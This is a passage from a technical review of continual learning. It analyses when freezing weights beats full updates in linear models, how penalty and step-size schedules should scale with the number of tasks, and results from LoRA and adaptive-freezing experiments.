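The optimum is calculated with $\eta$ and $\xi$ held constant as $p_2$ changes. This would be correct if the extra trainable weights were new and had ideal values of zero for both tasks. But changing how much of an existing network is frozen moves weights from one block to the other. Unfreezing a weight moves its squared length from $\|u\|^2$ to $\|q\|^2$, which lowers $\eta$ and can raise $\xi$.

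The effect can be large. Take a model with 1,000 weights, two identical tasks of 49 noise-free examples each, and ideal weights of total length 1, with the squared length spread evenly over the weights. Expected forgetting under frozen training is

$$49\,r\left[\frac{1-p_2/1000}{p_2-50}-\frac{1}{1000}\right].$$

Forgetting is 1.68 with 75 trained weights and 0.79 with 100. It reaches zero only when 525 weights are trainable and is lowest, at −0.05, when all 1,000 are, so 75 is no longer the optimum. Training a block of only 10 weights causes less forgetting than training a block of 100, but still causes 0.24.

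### A test with identical tasks

The claim that freezing is better when tasks are close is simplest to test on identical tasks, where the distance is zero. Suppose the shared block has 900 weights, the task-specific block has 100, and the new task has 49 noiseless examples.

He and colleagues give a condition for frozen training to have the lower error, averaged over both tasks. For tasks without noise and with the same ideal shared weights, it is

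$$\beta_1\|u_1\|^2+\beta_2\|u_2\|^2+\|q_2-q_1\|^2<\|q_1\|^2+\|q_2\|^2 .$$

The coefficients depend on the numbers of weights and examples, and for these numbers $\beta_1$ is 0.11 and $\beta_2$ is 4.56. When the tasks are identical, the condition becomes $4.67\|u\|^2<2\|q\|^2$, or

$$\|q\|^2>2.33\,\|u\|^2 .$$

So freezing does better only if the squared length of the 100 trained weights is more than 2.33 times that of the 900 frozen ones, which means the average squared weight must be more than 21 times as large in the trained block. The same condition determines which method forgets less, since the starting error and the two tasks are the same for both. He and colleagues' inequality therefore implies that a small task distance is not enough for freezing to do better.

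The reason is easier to see from the errors left by training on the old task. Call the error in the shared block $e_u$ and the error in the task-specific block $e_q$. After training on the new examples, the expected errors are

$$\text{frozen: }1.98\,e_u+0.51\,e_q,$$

$$\text{full: }0.951\,e_u+0.951\,e_q .$$

Training with one block frozen nearly halves the error $e_q$ in the other block. But the frozen block keeps its error $e_u$, which also acts as noise in training and adds another $0.98e_u$ to the total. Training both blocks reduces the error in each slightly. Freezing gives the lower total error only when $e_q$ is more than 2.33 times $e_u$.

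For other sizes, with $N$ weights in total and more than $n_2+1$ in the trained block, the ratio $e_q/e_u$ has to exceed

$$\frac{\dfrac{1}{p_2-n_2-1}+\dfrac1N}{\dfrac1{p_2}-\dfrac1N}.$$

This is always greater than 1, so most of the remaining error must lie in the trained block, even if that block holds only a small share of the weights. The requirement is weaker when the trained block is small enough for the new examples to determine its weights. With 10 trained weights out of 1,000 and 49 examples, freezing is better if $e_q$ is more than about a third of $e_u$.

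Similarity does still matter. Suppose that the ideal task-specific weights have equal length in both tasks but point in different directions. For the 900 and 100 weights above, He and colleagues' condition becomes

$$\text{cosine between }q_1\text{ and }q_2>2.33\,\frac{\|u\|^2}{\|q\|^2}.$$

If the trained block has three times the squared length of the frozen one, freezing is better only when the cosine exceeds 0.78, meaning the tasks are similar. If the two blocks have equal length, freezing isn't better even for identical tasks. He and colleagues say that tasks which meet their condition must be close. That is a fair reading in this case, but their broader conclusion is the converse, that close tasks meet the condition.

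### Errors that cross between the blocks

The formula for average error under frozen training contains another approximation, because it ignores how training on the old task mixes the shared and task-specific blocks. That training projects the combined weight vector onto the directions covered by the old task's inputs. Those directions involve both blocks, so some of the weight that belongs in one ends up in the other. The formula instead treats the blocks separately, with an error after the old task of $r\|u\|^2$ for the shared block and $r\|q\|^2$ for the task-specific block.

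The total error, $r(\|u\|^2+\|q\|^2)$, is correct. For a large model without noise, however, the shared block's expected error is approximately

$$r^2\|u\|^2+r(1-r)\frac{p}{N}\left(\|u\|^2+\|q\|^2\right),$$

where $N=p+p_1$. This equals $r\|u\|^2$ only if the shared block has the same share of the squared length as it has of the weights. In all other cases with $0<r<1$, the formula misplaces some of the error.

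Suppose all the ideal shared weights are zero. The old task's inputs include the shared features, so gradient descent uses them to help fit the examples and leaves non-zero values in weights that should be zero. Freezing then preserves this error, whereas the separate treatment gives the shared block no error.

The table gives the expected error on the old task when the old and new tasks are identical, with 900 shared weights, 100 task-specific weights, 49 new examples and ideal weights of total length 1.

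| Trained block's share of squared length | Old examples | Error before new task | Frozen, separate blocks | Frozen, blocks together | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 49 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 49 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Treating the blocks separately is an approximation that makes little difference with 49 old examples but reverses the result with 500. Freezing then looks clearly better than the full update, even though it raises the old task's error from 0.50 to 0.62.

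The condition for freezing to do better is therefore stricter than the published inequality. In this model, with 49 old examples, the trained block's squared length must be about 2.7 times the frozen block's, instead of 2.33 times. With 200 old examples, it must be about 5.7 times. Above roughly 333 old examples, freezing can't do better however the length is divided between the blocks, because the frozen weights contain too much of the task-specific signal.

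### When freezing protects the old task

If the ideal shared weights are the same for both tasks and there is no label noise, a full update's expected forgetting is

$$-\frac{n_2}{N}\left(\xi+r\|u\|^2\right).$$

When $\xi$ is positive, the full update's forgetting is negative, meaning that it improves the old task. When $\xi$ is negative, frozen training forgets more than the full update, because it multiplies the same damage by $n_2/p_2$ instead of the smaller $n_2/N$ and then adds noise. With more trained weights than examples, frozen training can therefore produce less forgetting than a full update only when both improve the old task.

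Suppose the model has learned the old task perfectly and the tasks differ by a squared distance of 0.1, all of it in the trained block. With the same 900 frozen weights, 100 trained weights and 49 examples, frozen training causes forgetting of 0.049, while the full update causes only 0.005. But the frozen model learns more of the new task, with an error of 0.051 compared with 0.095 for the full update.

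The usual intuition that freezing protects old knowledge applies better when the trained block is small and the data are plentiful but noisy. Suppose the old task is still perfectly learned and the squared distance is still 0.1, but only 10 weights are trainable and the new task has 900 examples with a noise variance of 0.1.

| | Forgetting | New-task error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 10 trained weights | 0.10 | 0.001 |
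| Full update, 1,000 trained weights | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Freezing gives far better results on both tasks. The full update has almost as many examples as weights, so fitting the noise distorts its weights badly. With freezing, there are 90 examples for each trained weight, so most of the noise can average out. This is probably the strongest case for freezing in linear regression. It depends on the engineer having chosen the right 10 weights to train, and on the other 990 already being accurate.

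Freezing can also protect shared weights that the new task would overwrite. Suppose the new task has 2,000 clean examples, enough to determine all 1,000 weights, and the two tasks' ideal weights differ by a squared distance of 0.1 in the trained block and 0.5 in the shared block. A full update reaches the new solution exactly but causes forgetting of 0.6. Frozen training limits forgetting to about 0.10 but leaves an error of about 0.50 on the new task. As the ideal shared weights move further apart, freezing prevents more forgetting but leaves more error on the new task. For forgetting alone, this contradicts the claim that freezing helps most when tasks are close.

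### Choosing what to freeze in a deep network

*Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* gives some support for dividing a deep network's weights into task-specific and shared groups. It tracked how different parts of a network changed during continual learning and found that only a few were strongly task-specific, while tasks could share the rest. Retraining only the sensitive parts on a small store of examples after the last task improved the results of existing methods.

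The sensitive parts included the last layer, the batch normalisation layers and the earlier convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image. Freezing the early layers could therefore hold fixed some of the weights that most need to change, even though the features in these layers are usually assumed to be general.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger benefit from freezing than the linear model would suggest. He trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on four tasks in turn: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive. One version used a full update. The other used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices $A$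 and $B$, so that the layer uses

$$W+BA .$$

The product $BA$ has as many entries as $W$ but is built from far fewer trainable numbers. Pandey gave it a rank of 8 and applied it to two of the matrices in each attention layer, which relates words to one another. Average forgetting over five runs was 19.9 points with the full update and 0.6 with LoRA. In RoBERTa, a similar model, the averages were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

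Pandey also froze different shares of BERT's existing weights. Networks with 86.5% or 93.0% of their parameters frozen forgot about as much as networks with none frozen, and forgetting dropped sharply only when more than about 95% were frozen. Training only the final classifier gave results close to LoRA's. This suggests that freezing nearly all the parameters, rather than the low-rank form of LoRA's update, protects against forgetting.

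But the frozen models also learned much less. Final average accuracy was 59.5% with LoRA and 64.5% with the full update. With four tasks, the average accuracy measured just after training on each task equals the final average plus three quarters of the forgetting, which is about 60% for LoRA and 79% for the full update. Always giving the more common answer would average about 60% on these tasks' validation sets, so the LoRA model may have learned very little to forget. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than a full update, but Pandey used the same rate for both.

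His comparison with elastic weight consolidation supports the same conclusion. That method lost 15.5 points to forgetting, far more than LoRA, but its final average accuracy of 67.0% was the highest of the three. He ran it with different random seeds, so the comparison is less exact.

Low average forgetting can also hide large losses on individual tasks. When Pandey added two more language tasks to the sequence, LoRA's average forgetting remained low compared with a full update's, but the LoRA model forgot much of how to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Most of that forgetting occurred when it began training on the fifth task.

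Pandey looked for a cause by measuring how similar the average internal activations for different tasks remained, using cosine similarity. In GPT-2, another language model, the similarity was 0.999 with the pretrained layers frozen and 0.894 after full training. Mean accuracy was slightly lower with freezing, 67.1% compared with 70.1%. The stable activations fit his explanation that tasks reuse a common set of features. But frozen layers would be expected to produce stable activations anyway, so these results don't show that the features suited the later tasks.

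In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied how much of an 18-layer image network they froze. Their five settings ranged from training only the last block of layers to training the whole network. They used five continual learning methods and five image datasets, with 11 task orders per dataset. Training more of the network was associated with larger gradients, more forgetting, and a stronger relationship between the two.

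Part of this relationship follows from how gradient length is defined. It is the square root of the sum of squared gradient components over the trainable weights, so unfreezing more weights at the same point can only increase it. Forgetting does not have to increase when more weights are trained. Iordache and colleagues expected that training only a small block would increase competition between tasks, because each task would overwrite the same few weights, while a full update could spread the changes out. The linear model suggests that freezing would increase forgetting for the same reason, but in their experiments networks with more frozen layers forgot less.

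One possible explanation is that no weight in the linear model has a special role, while changes to the early layers of a deep network alter the inputs to every later layer. Freezing those early layers prevents a kind of damage that doesn't occur in linear regression. Changing only the number of trainable layers also changed which continual learning method performed best.

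## The case for calculating how large each update should be

He and colleagues looked for the number of trained weights that gives the least forgetting. This is a flawed way to choose the size of an update, because a network that never changes forgets nothing. Their formula gives a useful optimum only when training on the new task can improve performance on the old one.

A penalty on movement shows the problem in numbers. Suppose that training on the new task minimises

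$$\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda p\,\|w-w_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the new inputs, $y$ holds their outputs, $w_{\text{prev}}$ holds the old weights and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. The number of weights, $p$, keeps strengths comparable between models of different sizes. Take a large linear model with twice as many weights as examples and no label noise. It has learned the old task perfectly, and the two tasks' ideal weights are a squared distance of 1 apart. Formulas by Karpel and colleagues then give these expected errors after training on the new task:

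| Penalty strength | Old-task error | New-task error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| No update | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Forgetting falls with each row of the table, but average error is lowest at a strength of about 0.8. This strength is best whatever the distance between the tasks, because every error in the table is proportional to the square of that distance.

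Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, point out that forgetting can be negative, a second weakness of the measure. A model whose error on a task falls from 0.9 to 0.5 scores better than one whose error rises from 0.1 to 0.2, although the first model's final error is 2.5 times as high.

The work on calculated updates therefore minimises average error. For $T$ tasks with ideal weights $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and final weights $\hat w_T$, Karpel and colleagues define it as

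$$G_T=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat w_T-w_i\|^2 .$$

The last task counts as much as any other, so not learning it worsens the overall result. Levinstein and colleagues instead use the loss on training examples, averaged over either the tasks seen so far or the whole collection from which the tasks are drawn.

### Tasks that one set of weights can solve

Levinstein and colleagues study linear regression tasks that a single set of weights, $w^*$, fits exactly. The learner starts from zero and trains on $k$ tasks in sequence, each drawn at random with replacement from a fixed collection. The results are worst-case guarantees over all such collections, with inputs of any structure.

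No method can guarantee an average loss that falls faster than $1/k$. One counterexample is a collection of $k$ tasks in which all but one are identical. The probability that $k$ random picks all miss the odd task is $(1-1/k)^k$, which is about 37% for large $k$. When that happens, the learner can only guess the odd task's solution, so its loss on that task stays at some constant level. Averaged over all $k$ tasks, that loss is a multiple of $1/k$.

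The guarantees for actual methods were much weaker. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) had proved an upper bound of order $1/k^{1/4}$ for training each task to convergence with no penalty. At that rate, cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many tasks, compared with ten times as many at a rate of $1/k$.

Levinstein and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding a penalty. Write $\mu$ for $\lambda p$, the full coefficient of the squared movement, and $R^2$ for the largest curvature of any task's loss. With a fixed coefficient of $\mu=R^2(\ln k-1)$, the expected average loss is at most

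$$\frac{5R^2\|w^*\|^2\ln k}{k}.$$

With a coefficient that rises from task to task,

$$\mu_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2},$$

the bound becomes $20R^2\|w^*\|^2/(k+1)$, which has the best possible rate. Over 1,000 tasks, this coefficient starts at about $4.3R^2$, rises slowly for most of the sequence and reaches about $2{,}170R^2$ at the last task.

All-zero weights have a loss of at most $\tfrac12R^2\|w^*\|^2$, and the constants in both bounds are so large that neither is lower than this until there are about 36 tasks. The rising coefficient has the better bound only from about 51 tasks. Most image benchmarks have five or ten tasks, too few for these guarantees to justify preferring one strength to another.

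A rising penalty is consistent with some existing practice. Levinstein and colleagues note that lowering the learning rate after each task, as in Mirzadeh and colleagues' stable recipe, has a similar effect. In elastic weight consolidation, the importance values also tend to start small and may grow as tasks accumulate. In a long sequence, the model has most to learn during the first tasks, so this weak early protection may be appropriate, though some researchers saw it as a fault.

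### A whole task as one gradient step

The proof treats learning a complete task as one step of stochastic gradient descent, with a randomly chosen task in place of the one randomly chosen example that the method normally uses at each step.

Let $v$ be the exact fit to the current task that lies nearest to the old weights. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives

$$w-w_{\text{prev}}=(X^\top X+\mu I)^{-1}X^\top X\,(v-w_{\text{prev}}).$$

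In a direction where the task's loss has curvature $s$, the weights therefore move a fraction

$$\frac{s}{s+\mu}$$

of the way to $v$. With $\mu=1$, they cover 80% of the gap in a direction of curvature 4, 9% where the curvature is 0.1, and none of it where the curvature is zero.

Now define a substitute, or surrogate, loss with exactly these fractions as its curvatures:

$$f(w)=\frac12\sum_i\frac{s_i}{s_i+\mu}\,(w-v)_i^2 ,$$

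where $(w-v)_i$ is the part of $w-v$ along direction $i$. One gradient step on $f$ with a step size of 1 moves the weights by the same fractions, so it ends at the penalised solution. The true loss always lies between $\mu f$ and $(\mu+R^2)f$, which means that a guarantee for the surrogate also limits the true loss. The same construction works when the learner takes $N$ ordinary gradient steps of size $\gamma$ with no penalty. The fraction is then $1-(1-\gamma s)^N$.

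When training runs to convergence without a penalty, the fraction is 1 in every direction that the task's examples cover. Existing theory gave only weak guarantees for the final weights after steps that large. A penalty shortens the steps, and the fixed coefficient above limits the fraction to $1/\ln k$, or 14% for 1,000 tasks.

Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the penalty was necessary or only made the proof easier. Later work showed that it isn't necessary for these tasks. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved the guarantee for unpenalised training to $1/\sqrt k$. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) then proved a $1/k$ guarantee for a method that solves linear equations one at a time, which is equivalent to fitting one regression task after another.

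Two AI models produced that proof. Gemini Deep Think suggested a connection with functional analysis but supported it with a theorem that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT Pro then found a complete argument. The argument compares a sequence of $k+1$ tasks with the $k+1$ shorter sequences that each leave out one task. Each shorter sequence behaves, on average, like an ordinary sequence of $k$ tasks. The combined effect of all the omissions stays below a fixed limit, so the average effect of one omission is of order $1/k$.

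Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof and apply it to continual learning. Their result implies that unpenalised training has an average loss of at most $4.5R^2\|w^*\|^2/(k+1)$, which is less than a quarter of the bound for the rising penalty. The guarantees therefore no longer give a reason to limit the updates when one set of weights fits every task exactly and the tasks come in random order.

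### Why noise calls for smaller updates

Label noise changes that conclusion. In Lin and colleagues' model, unpenalised training fits the noise in every task exactly. With $p$ weights, $n$ examples per task and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error settles at $p\sigma^2/(p-n-1)$, and training on more tasks doesn't reduce it. For a large model with twice as many weights as examples per task, and with $\sigma^2=1$, this error is about 2. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of only 1 if the ideal weights have length 1.

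Learning from many noisy tasks is like estimating an average when the learner can store only its current estimate. Each task provides a noisy reading of the weights that all the tasks share, and the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards that reading. If $\varepsilon$ is large, noise in the latest readings strongly affects the estimate. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the variance of the estimate never falls below a nineteenth of a single reading's variance, even after a million tasks. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner averages over more readings, but its estimate moves only slowly from its starting point.

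The natural choice of $\varepsilon=1/T$ for $T$ tasks is slightly too small. It leaves 37% of the original gap, or about 14% of the squared error, no matter how large $T$ is. After $T$ tasks the remaining share of the squared starting error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2T}\approx e^{-2\varepsilon T},$$

while the noise contributes an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. To bring the first down to roughly $1/T$, close to the size of the second, $2\varepsilon T$ has to be about $\ln T$. The best fraction is therefore about $\ln T/(2T)$. For 1,000 tasks this is 0.35%, and only 0.1% of the squared starting error remains.

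A strong penalty moves the weights an average fraction of about $n/(p\lambda)$ towards each task's ideal weights. The best strength should therefore grow like $T/\ln T$, and Karpel and colleagues prove that it does. They let each task's ideal weights vary randomly and independently around a common mean $\bar w$, with total variance $V$. If the inputs have variance 1 and the learner starts from zero, the best fixed strength for large $T$ is approximately

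$$\lambda=\frac{2(n/p)\,T}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{4(n/p)\,T\,\|\bar w\|^2}{\sigma^2+(1+n/p)V}\right)} .$$

The formula balances error from label noise, the starting weights, and differences between tasks. The formula doesn't apply when all tasks have the same ideal weights and there is no label noise. In that case the best penalty strength is close to zero, which agrees with the guarantees for unpenalised training.

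The effect is large. For twice as many weights as examples, $\sigma^2=1$ and the same ideal weights of length 1 in every task, Karpel and colleagues' exact expression gives these average errors:

| Penalty strength | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.0050 |
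| Predicted best | 0.24 | 0.033 | 0.0043 |

The predicted best penalty strengths are 3.3, 19 and 132. A weak penalty helps early on, but the results then stop improving because it keeps replacing old noise with new noise. A strong penalty barely helps over ten tasks but works extremely well over a thousand.

Task distance has little effect on the best strength. Two tasks in this model lie an average squared distance of $2V$ apart, and $V$ appears only inside the logarithm. Raising $V$ from 0 to 4, so that tasks typically lie further from one another than from zero, increases the best strength for 1,000 tasks only from 132 to 177, whereas going from 10 tasks to 1,000 multiplies it by about 40.

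Distance determines how good the result can be. As the number of tasks and the penalty strength both grow, the weights approach the common mean and the average error approaches $V$. No single set of weights can do much better when many tasks have different solutions. If the penalty strength stays fixed while the number of tasks grows, the average error eventually rises, because the final weights mainly reflect recent tasks, which make up a shrinking share of the total.

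### Limiting the gradient steps instead

A penalty requires the learner to minimise the penalised loss fully on every task, which can be expensive. Karpel and Soudry study the cheaper alternative of taking $N$ gradient steps of size $\gamma$ on each task and then stopping. When $N\gamma$ is small, those steps cover an average fraction $N\gamma$ of the gap to the task's ideal weights. The same reasoning then gives a best step size of order

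$$\frac{\ln T}{NT}.$$

At this level of approximation, only the product of step size and number of steps matters, so an engineer could take fewer steps instead of smaller ones. The full result replaces $\ln T$ with the logarithm from the formula for the best penalty and divides the whole expression by 2. With a step size of this order, the average error matches that of the best equal penalty up to a correction that shrinks like $1/T$. In simulations with 80 weights, 50 examples per task and 20 steps, the two methods gave the same error once Karpel and Soudry had tuned both.

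They suggest finding the best step size on a short sequence and then scaling it. From 10 tasks to 1,000, the factor is

$$\frac{10}{1000}\times\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 10}=0.01\times3=0.03 .$$

If a step size of 0.1 works best for 10 tasks, the estimated best step size for 1,000 tasks is 0.003. The engineer can use this estimate instead of running all 1,000 tasks many times with different step sizes.

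For the penalty, Karpel and colleagues instead recommend ignoring the logarithm, because unknown constants may dominate it, and multiplying the strength by 100 when the number of tasks rises from 10 to 1,000. That works when noise is very low, since the logarithm is then large and changes little in proportion. In the noisy example in the table, multiplying the strength of 3.3 by 100 gives an error of about 0.05 after 1,000 tasks, about 12 times the best value. Including the logarithm multiplies the strength by 33 and gives an error of 0.0046, so the factor of 0.03 looks safer when labels are noisy.

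### Tests on handwritten digits

Both groups tested their rules on MNIST, whose pixels are not independent inputs. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

Karpel and colleagues tested the penalty on 500 training images and 200 test images, flipping each training label with probability 0.2. They trained a linear model and a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units, and averaged the results over five runs. In some tests, the tasks differed only in which labels were wrong. In others, the labels for each task came from a slightly different copy of one reference model. The best penalty strength grew roughly as $T/\ln T$ in every case.

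The exact values the formula predicted were less accurate. In a linear test on digits, the best strength differed from the predicted one by what looked like a constant factor. After Karpel and colleagues transformed the images to remove correlations between pixels, the predicted and best strengths agreed almost perfectly. Tuning on a short sequence measures the constant directly, so the scaling rule can be useful even where the full formula is wrong.

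Karpel and Soudry trained a network with 200 hidden units for 10 gradient steps per task. They added noise with a variance of 0.4 to labels of 0 or 1 and averaged the results over 15 runs. For the linear model, they used a variance of 0.1 and five runs. The best step size followed $\ln T/T$ in both models, whether the tasks shared one reference model or used noisy copies of it.

These results show that the scaling is not limited to linear models with independent inputs. But the tasks tested are all essentially the same problem with different noise. None requires a network to learn ten new classes while keeping ten old ones, so the tests provide little evidence about how large an update should be when the new task needs new features.

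### When one strength for all weights is not enough

A single number also applies equally to every weight. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights and 100 noise-free examples, and only 10 weights need to change. With an equal penalty, the model can remove at most a tenth of the squared error on average, because it spreads the change over all 1,000 weights. A penalty that holds the other 990 in place and leaves those 10 free can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Karpel and Soudry's proof against equal penalties uses a case of this kind.

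They also compared the two penalties on digit images with artificial labels. When 100 of the ideal weights were 1 and the rest were 0, the best set of individual strengths gave a much lower error than the best single strength. When all the ideal weights were 1, a single strength was best. They calculated the individual strengths from the true solution, which an engineer wouldn't have.

If one set of weights fits every task, a penalty could prevent all forgetting on the training examples, given unlimited memory. Levinstein and colleagues note that this can require a matrix with a strength for every pair of weights, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. They prove that when the penalty is equally strong for every weight, no schedule of strengths can guarantee that the loss on tasks already seen falls faster than $1/k$.

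### Unknown sequence length and changing tasks

The main objection to these rules is that the engineer has to know $T$ in advance. Levinstein and colleagues' rising penalty has the same requirement, since $k$ appears in every coefficient. A wrong value can make the error much larger. In the noisy example above, the best strength for 1,000 tasks leaves an error of 0.93 if the sequence stops after 10. The best strength for 10 tasks leaves an error of about 0.13 if the sequence continues to 1,000, roughly 29 times the error with the right strength.

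Part of this difficulty comes from keeping the strength fixed. With the best fixed fraction for 1,000 tasks, the first task has only about 3% as much influence on the final weights as the last. A plain average gives every reading the same influence, and the learner can compute it without knowing $T$ by moving $1/t$ of the way towards reading number $t$. The corresponding penalty, $\lambda_t=(n/p)\,t$, grows with each task. In the same example, it gives an error of 0.22 after 10 tasks and about 0.002 after 1,000, both lower than the errors with the best fixed strength. Not knowing the length of the sequence therefore matters less when the strength can change, at least if all the tasks share one solution.

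Tuning on a short sequence is also risky, because the scaling laws hold only for sufficiently large $T$. When Karpel and Soudry combined a penalty with a limited number of gradient steps on MNIST, the best penalty strength began to grow nearly in proportion to $T$ only after many tasks. Ten tasks may therefore be too few to give a reliable starting value.

The assumption that tasks vary around a common mean is harder to remove. A customer's preferences or a fraudster's methods may change for good, and an ever smaller update then averages over solutions that no longer apply. Karpel and Soudry examine a regular version of this, in which the ideal weights of task $i$ are

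$$w_i=A+\sin(2\pi f i)\,B .$$

Here $A$ is a fixed centre, $B$ sets the direction and size of the swing, and $f$ sets how quickly the tasks repeat. In a numerical search with 100 weights and five gradient steps per task, the best step size did not shrink to zero as the number of tasks grew. With a very small step size, the weights would settle near $A$ and never follow the swing.

Part of the difference comes from a change of goal, because for these repeating tasks Karpel and Soudry measure error only on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the latest one. If every past task counted equally, as in $G_T$, the best single set of weights over many cycles would still be $A$, and very small steps would be the right way to reach it. Before calculating a step size, an engineer therefore has to decide whether the network should serve all past tasks or mainly those like the current one. A rule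 that reacts to each task as it arrives might detect that the tasks have changed, but the engineer would still have to make this decision.

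## Frozen, full and adaptive updates compared on image tasks

He et al. propose a rule for image classifiers that decides, before each new task, how much of the network to freeze, without needing to know how many more tasks will follow. They compare it with frozen training and a full update, but not with reinitialisation. They use the same experiments to test their theoretical claim that freezing works better when tasks are close in parameter space.

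### How the adaptive rule works

The classifier has nine blocks of convolutional layers followed by an output layer. Training on the first task can change every weight. Before each later task $t$, the rule takes a sample $x_t$ of the new images and calculates the gradient of their loss at the current weights:

$$g_t=\nabla L(x_t;\theta_{t-1}).$$

It then compares this gradient with the one stored for the previous task, by default using cosine similarity:

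$$s_t=\frac{g_t^\top g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}.$$

If $s_t$ is above a threshold, the rule treats the tasks as related and freezes a few more blocks. If it is below, the rule unfreezes the same number of blocks so that more of the network can adapt. The unfrozen part of the network then trains on the new task. The number of frozen blocks changes by a fixed step each time, so it depends on the whole sequence of tasks so far, and one very unusual task can unfreeze only a few blocks.

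The rule uses only one conclusion from the theory, that closer tasks call for more freezing. It doesn't use He and colleagues' formula for the best number of trainable weights, which requires knowing both tasks' ideal weights.

Gradient direction is a poor substitute for task distance, even in linear regression. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the expected gradient of task $i$ at weights $w$ is $2(w-w_i)$, so gradient descent moves straight towards the ideal weights $w_i$. The cosine therefore measures the angle between the directions to two solutions, not the distance between them. If the current weights are (0, 0), the solutions (1, 0) and (10, 0) lie in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 although the task distance is 9. For the solutions (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the cosine is 0 and the distance is only 0.14. The rule would freeze more of the network for the first pair,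 even though its solutions are farther apart.

The comparison is also noisy. For the second task, the rule measures both gradients at the weights where training on the first task ended. The first task's gradient is close to zero there, and its direction may depend mostly on which images are in the sample. From the third task onwards, the rule compares gradients measured at different weights, so they can disagree even if the tasks are identical. For example, if a model has a single weight whose ideal value is 1 in both tasks, the gradient is negative at 0 and positive at 2. The cosine between those two gradients is −1, even though the task distance is zero.

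When both gradients do come from the same weights, a small step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the old task's loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$, so a negative cosine is a sign that training will damage the old task. That would be a reason to protect more of the network, but the rule frees more blocks, which favours learning the new task over keeping the old one.

### Accuracy and forgetting

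He and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST with scrambled pixels, and CUB-200, which has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 bird species. They also made a version of CIFAR-100 in which tasks share some classes and a version of CUB-200 with corrupted images. The first six rows are averages over three runs.

| Images | Accuracy: full | Frozen | Adaptive | Forgetting: full | Frozen | Adaptive |
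|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.74% | 75.98% | 80.55% | 23.30 | 21.10 | 19.51 |
| Scrambled MNIST | 75.97% | 76.78% | 77.99% | 30.76 | 29.21 | 28.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.27% | 43.38% | 47.19% | 24.84 | 23.96 | 24.15 |
| CIFAR-100, shared classes | 43.78% | 44.23% | 50.21% | 22.45 | 20.84 | 20.03 |
| CUB-200 | 37.98% | 37.15% | 39.01% | 21.28 | 21.18 | 20.76 |
| CUB-200, corrupted | 37.17% | 37.24% | 41.26% | 23.21 | 23.96 | 22.76 |
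| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 37.79% | 37.59% | 39.09% | 46.68 | 45.88 | 45.08 |
| CUB-200, 20 tasks | 34.37% | 34.90% | 36.24% | 40.45 | 36.53 | 39.60 |

The adaptive rule has the highest average accuracy in every row, 1 to 6 points above the full update. Freezing and the full update are always within 1.1 points of each other.

The paper's summary makes the adaptive rule look better on forgetting than it was, because the "improvement" figures compare it only with the full update. Freezing led to less forgetting than the adaptive rule on ordinary CIFAR-100 (23.96 points against 24.15), though the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. It also led to less forgetting on CUB-200 with 20 tasks (36.53 against 39.60). That gap is larger than any reduction in forgetting that the adaptive rule achieved over freezing, but the 20-task results have no error bars.

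Freezing reduced learning a little. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on each task just after training on it was 57.4% with freezing and 60.7% with the full update. Freezing also scored lower on the other three standard benchmarks. The adaptive rule scored 67.3% on CIFAR-100, which is surprising because it lets no more of the network change than a full update does. Holding some blocks fixed may have preserved useful features or reduced overfitting. But He and colleagues' comparison does not include a network with a fixed, intermediate number of frozen blocks, or one where that number changes at random, so it is hard to say whether comparing gradients helped.

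There is a more serious problem with the forgetting figures. By the paper's own definitions, forgetting is proportional to the gap between current-task accuracy and average accuracy, and always larger than it. On CUB-200 the adaptive rule's gap is 60.69 − 39.01, or 21.68 points, yet its reported forgetting is 20.76, which is impossible for any number of tasks. These are the gaps wherever He and colleagues report both accuracies:

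| Images | Full | Frozen | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Scrambled MNIST | 21.9 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| CUB-200 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 21.7 |
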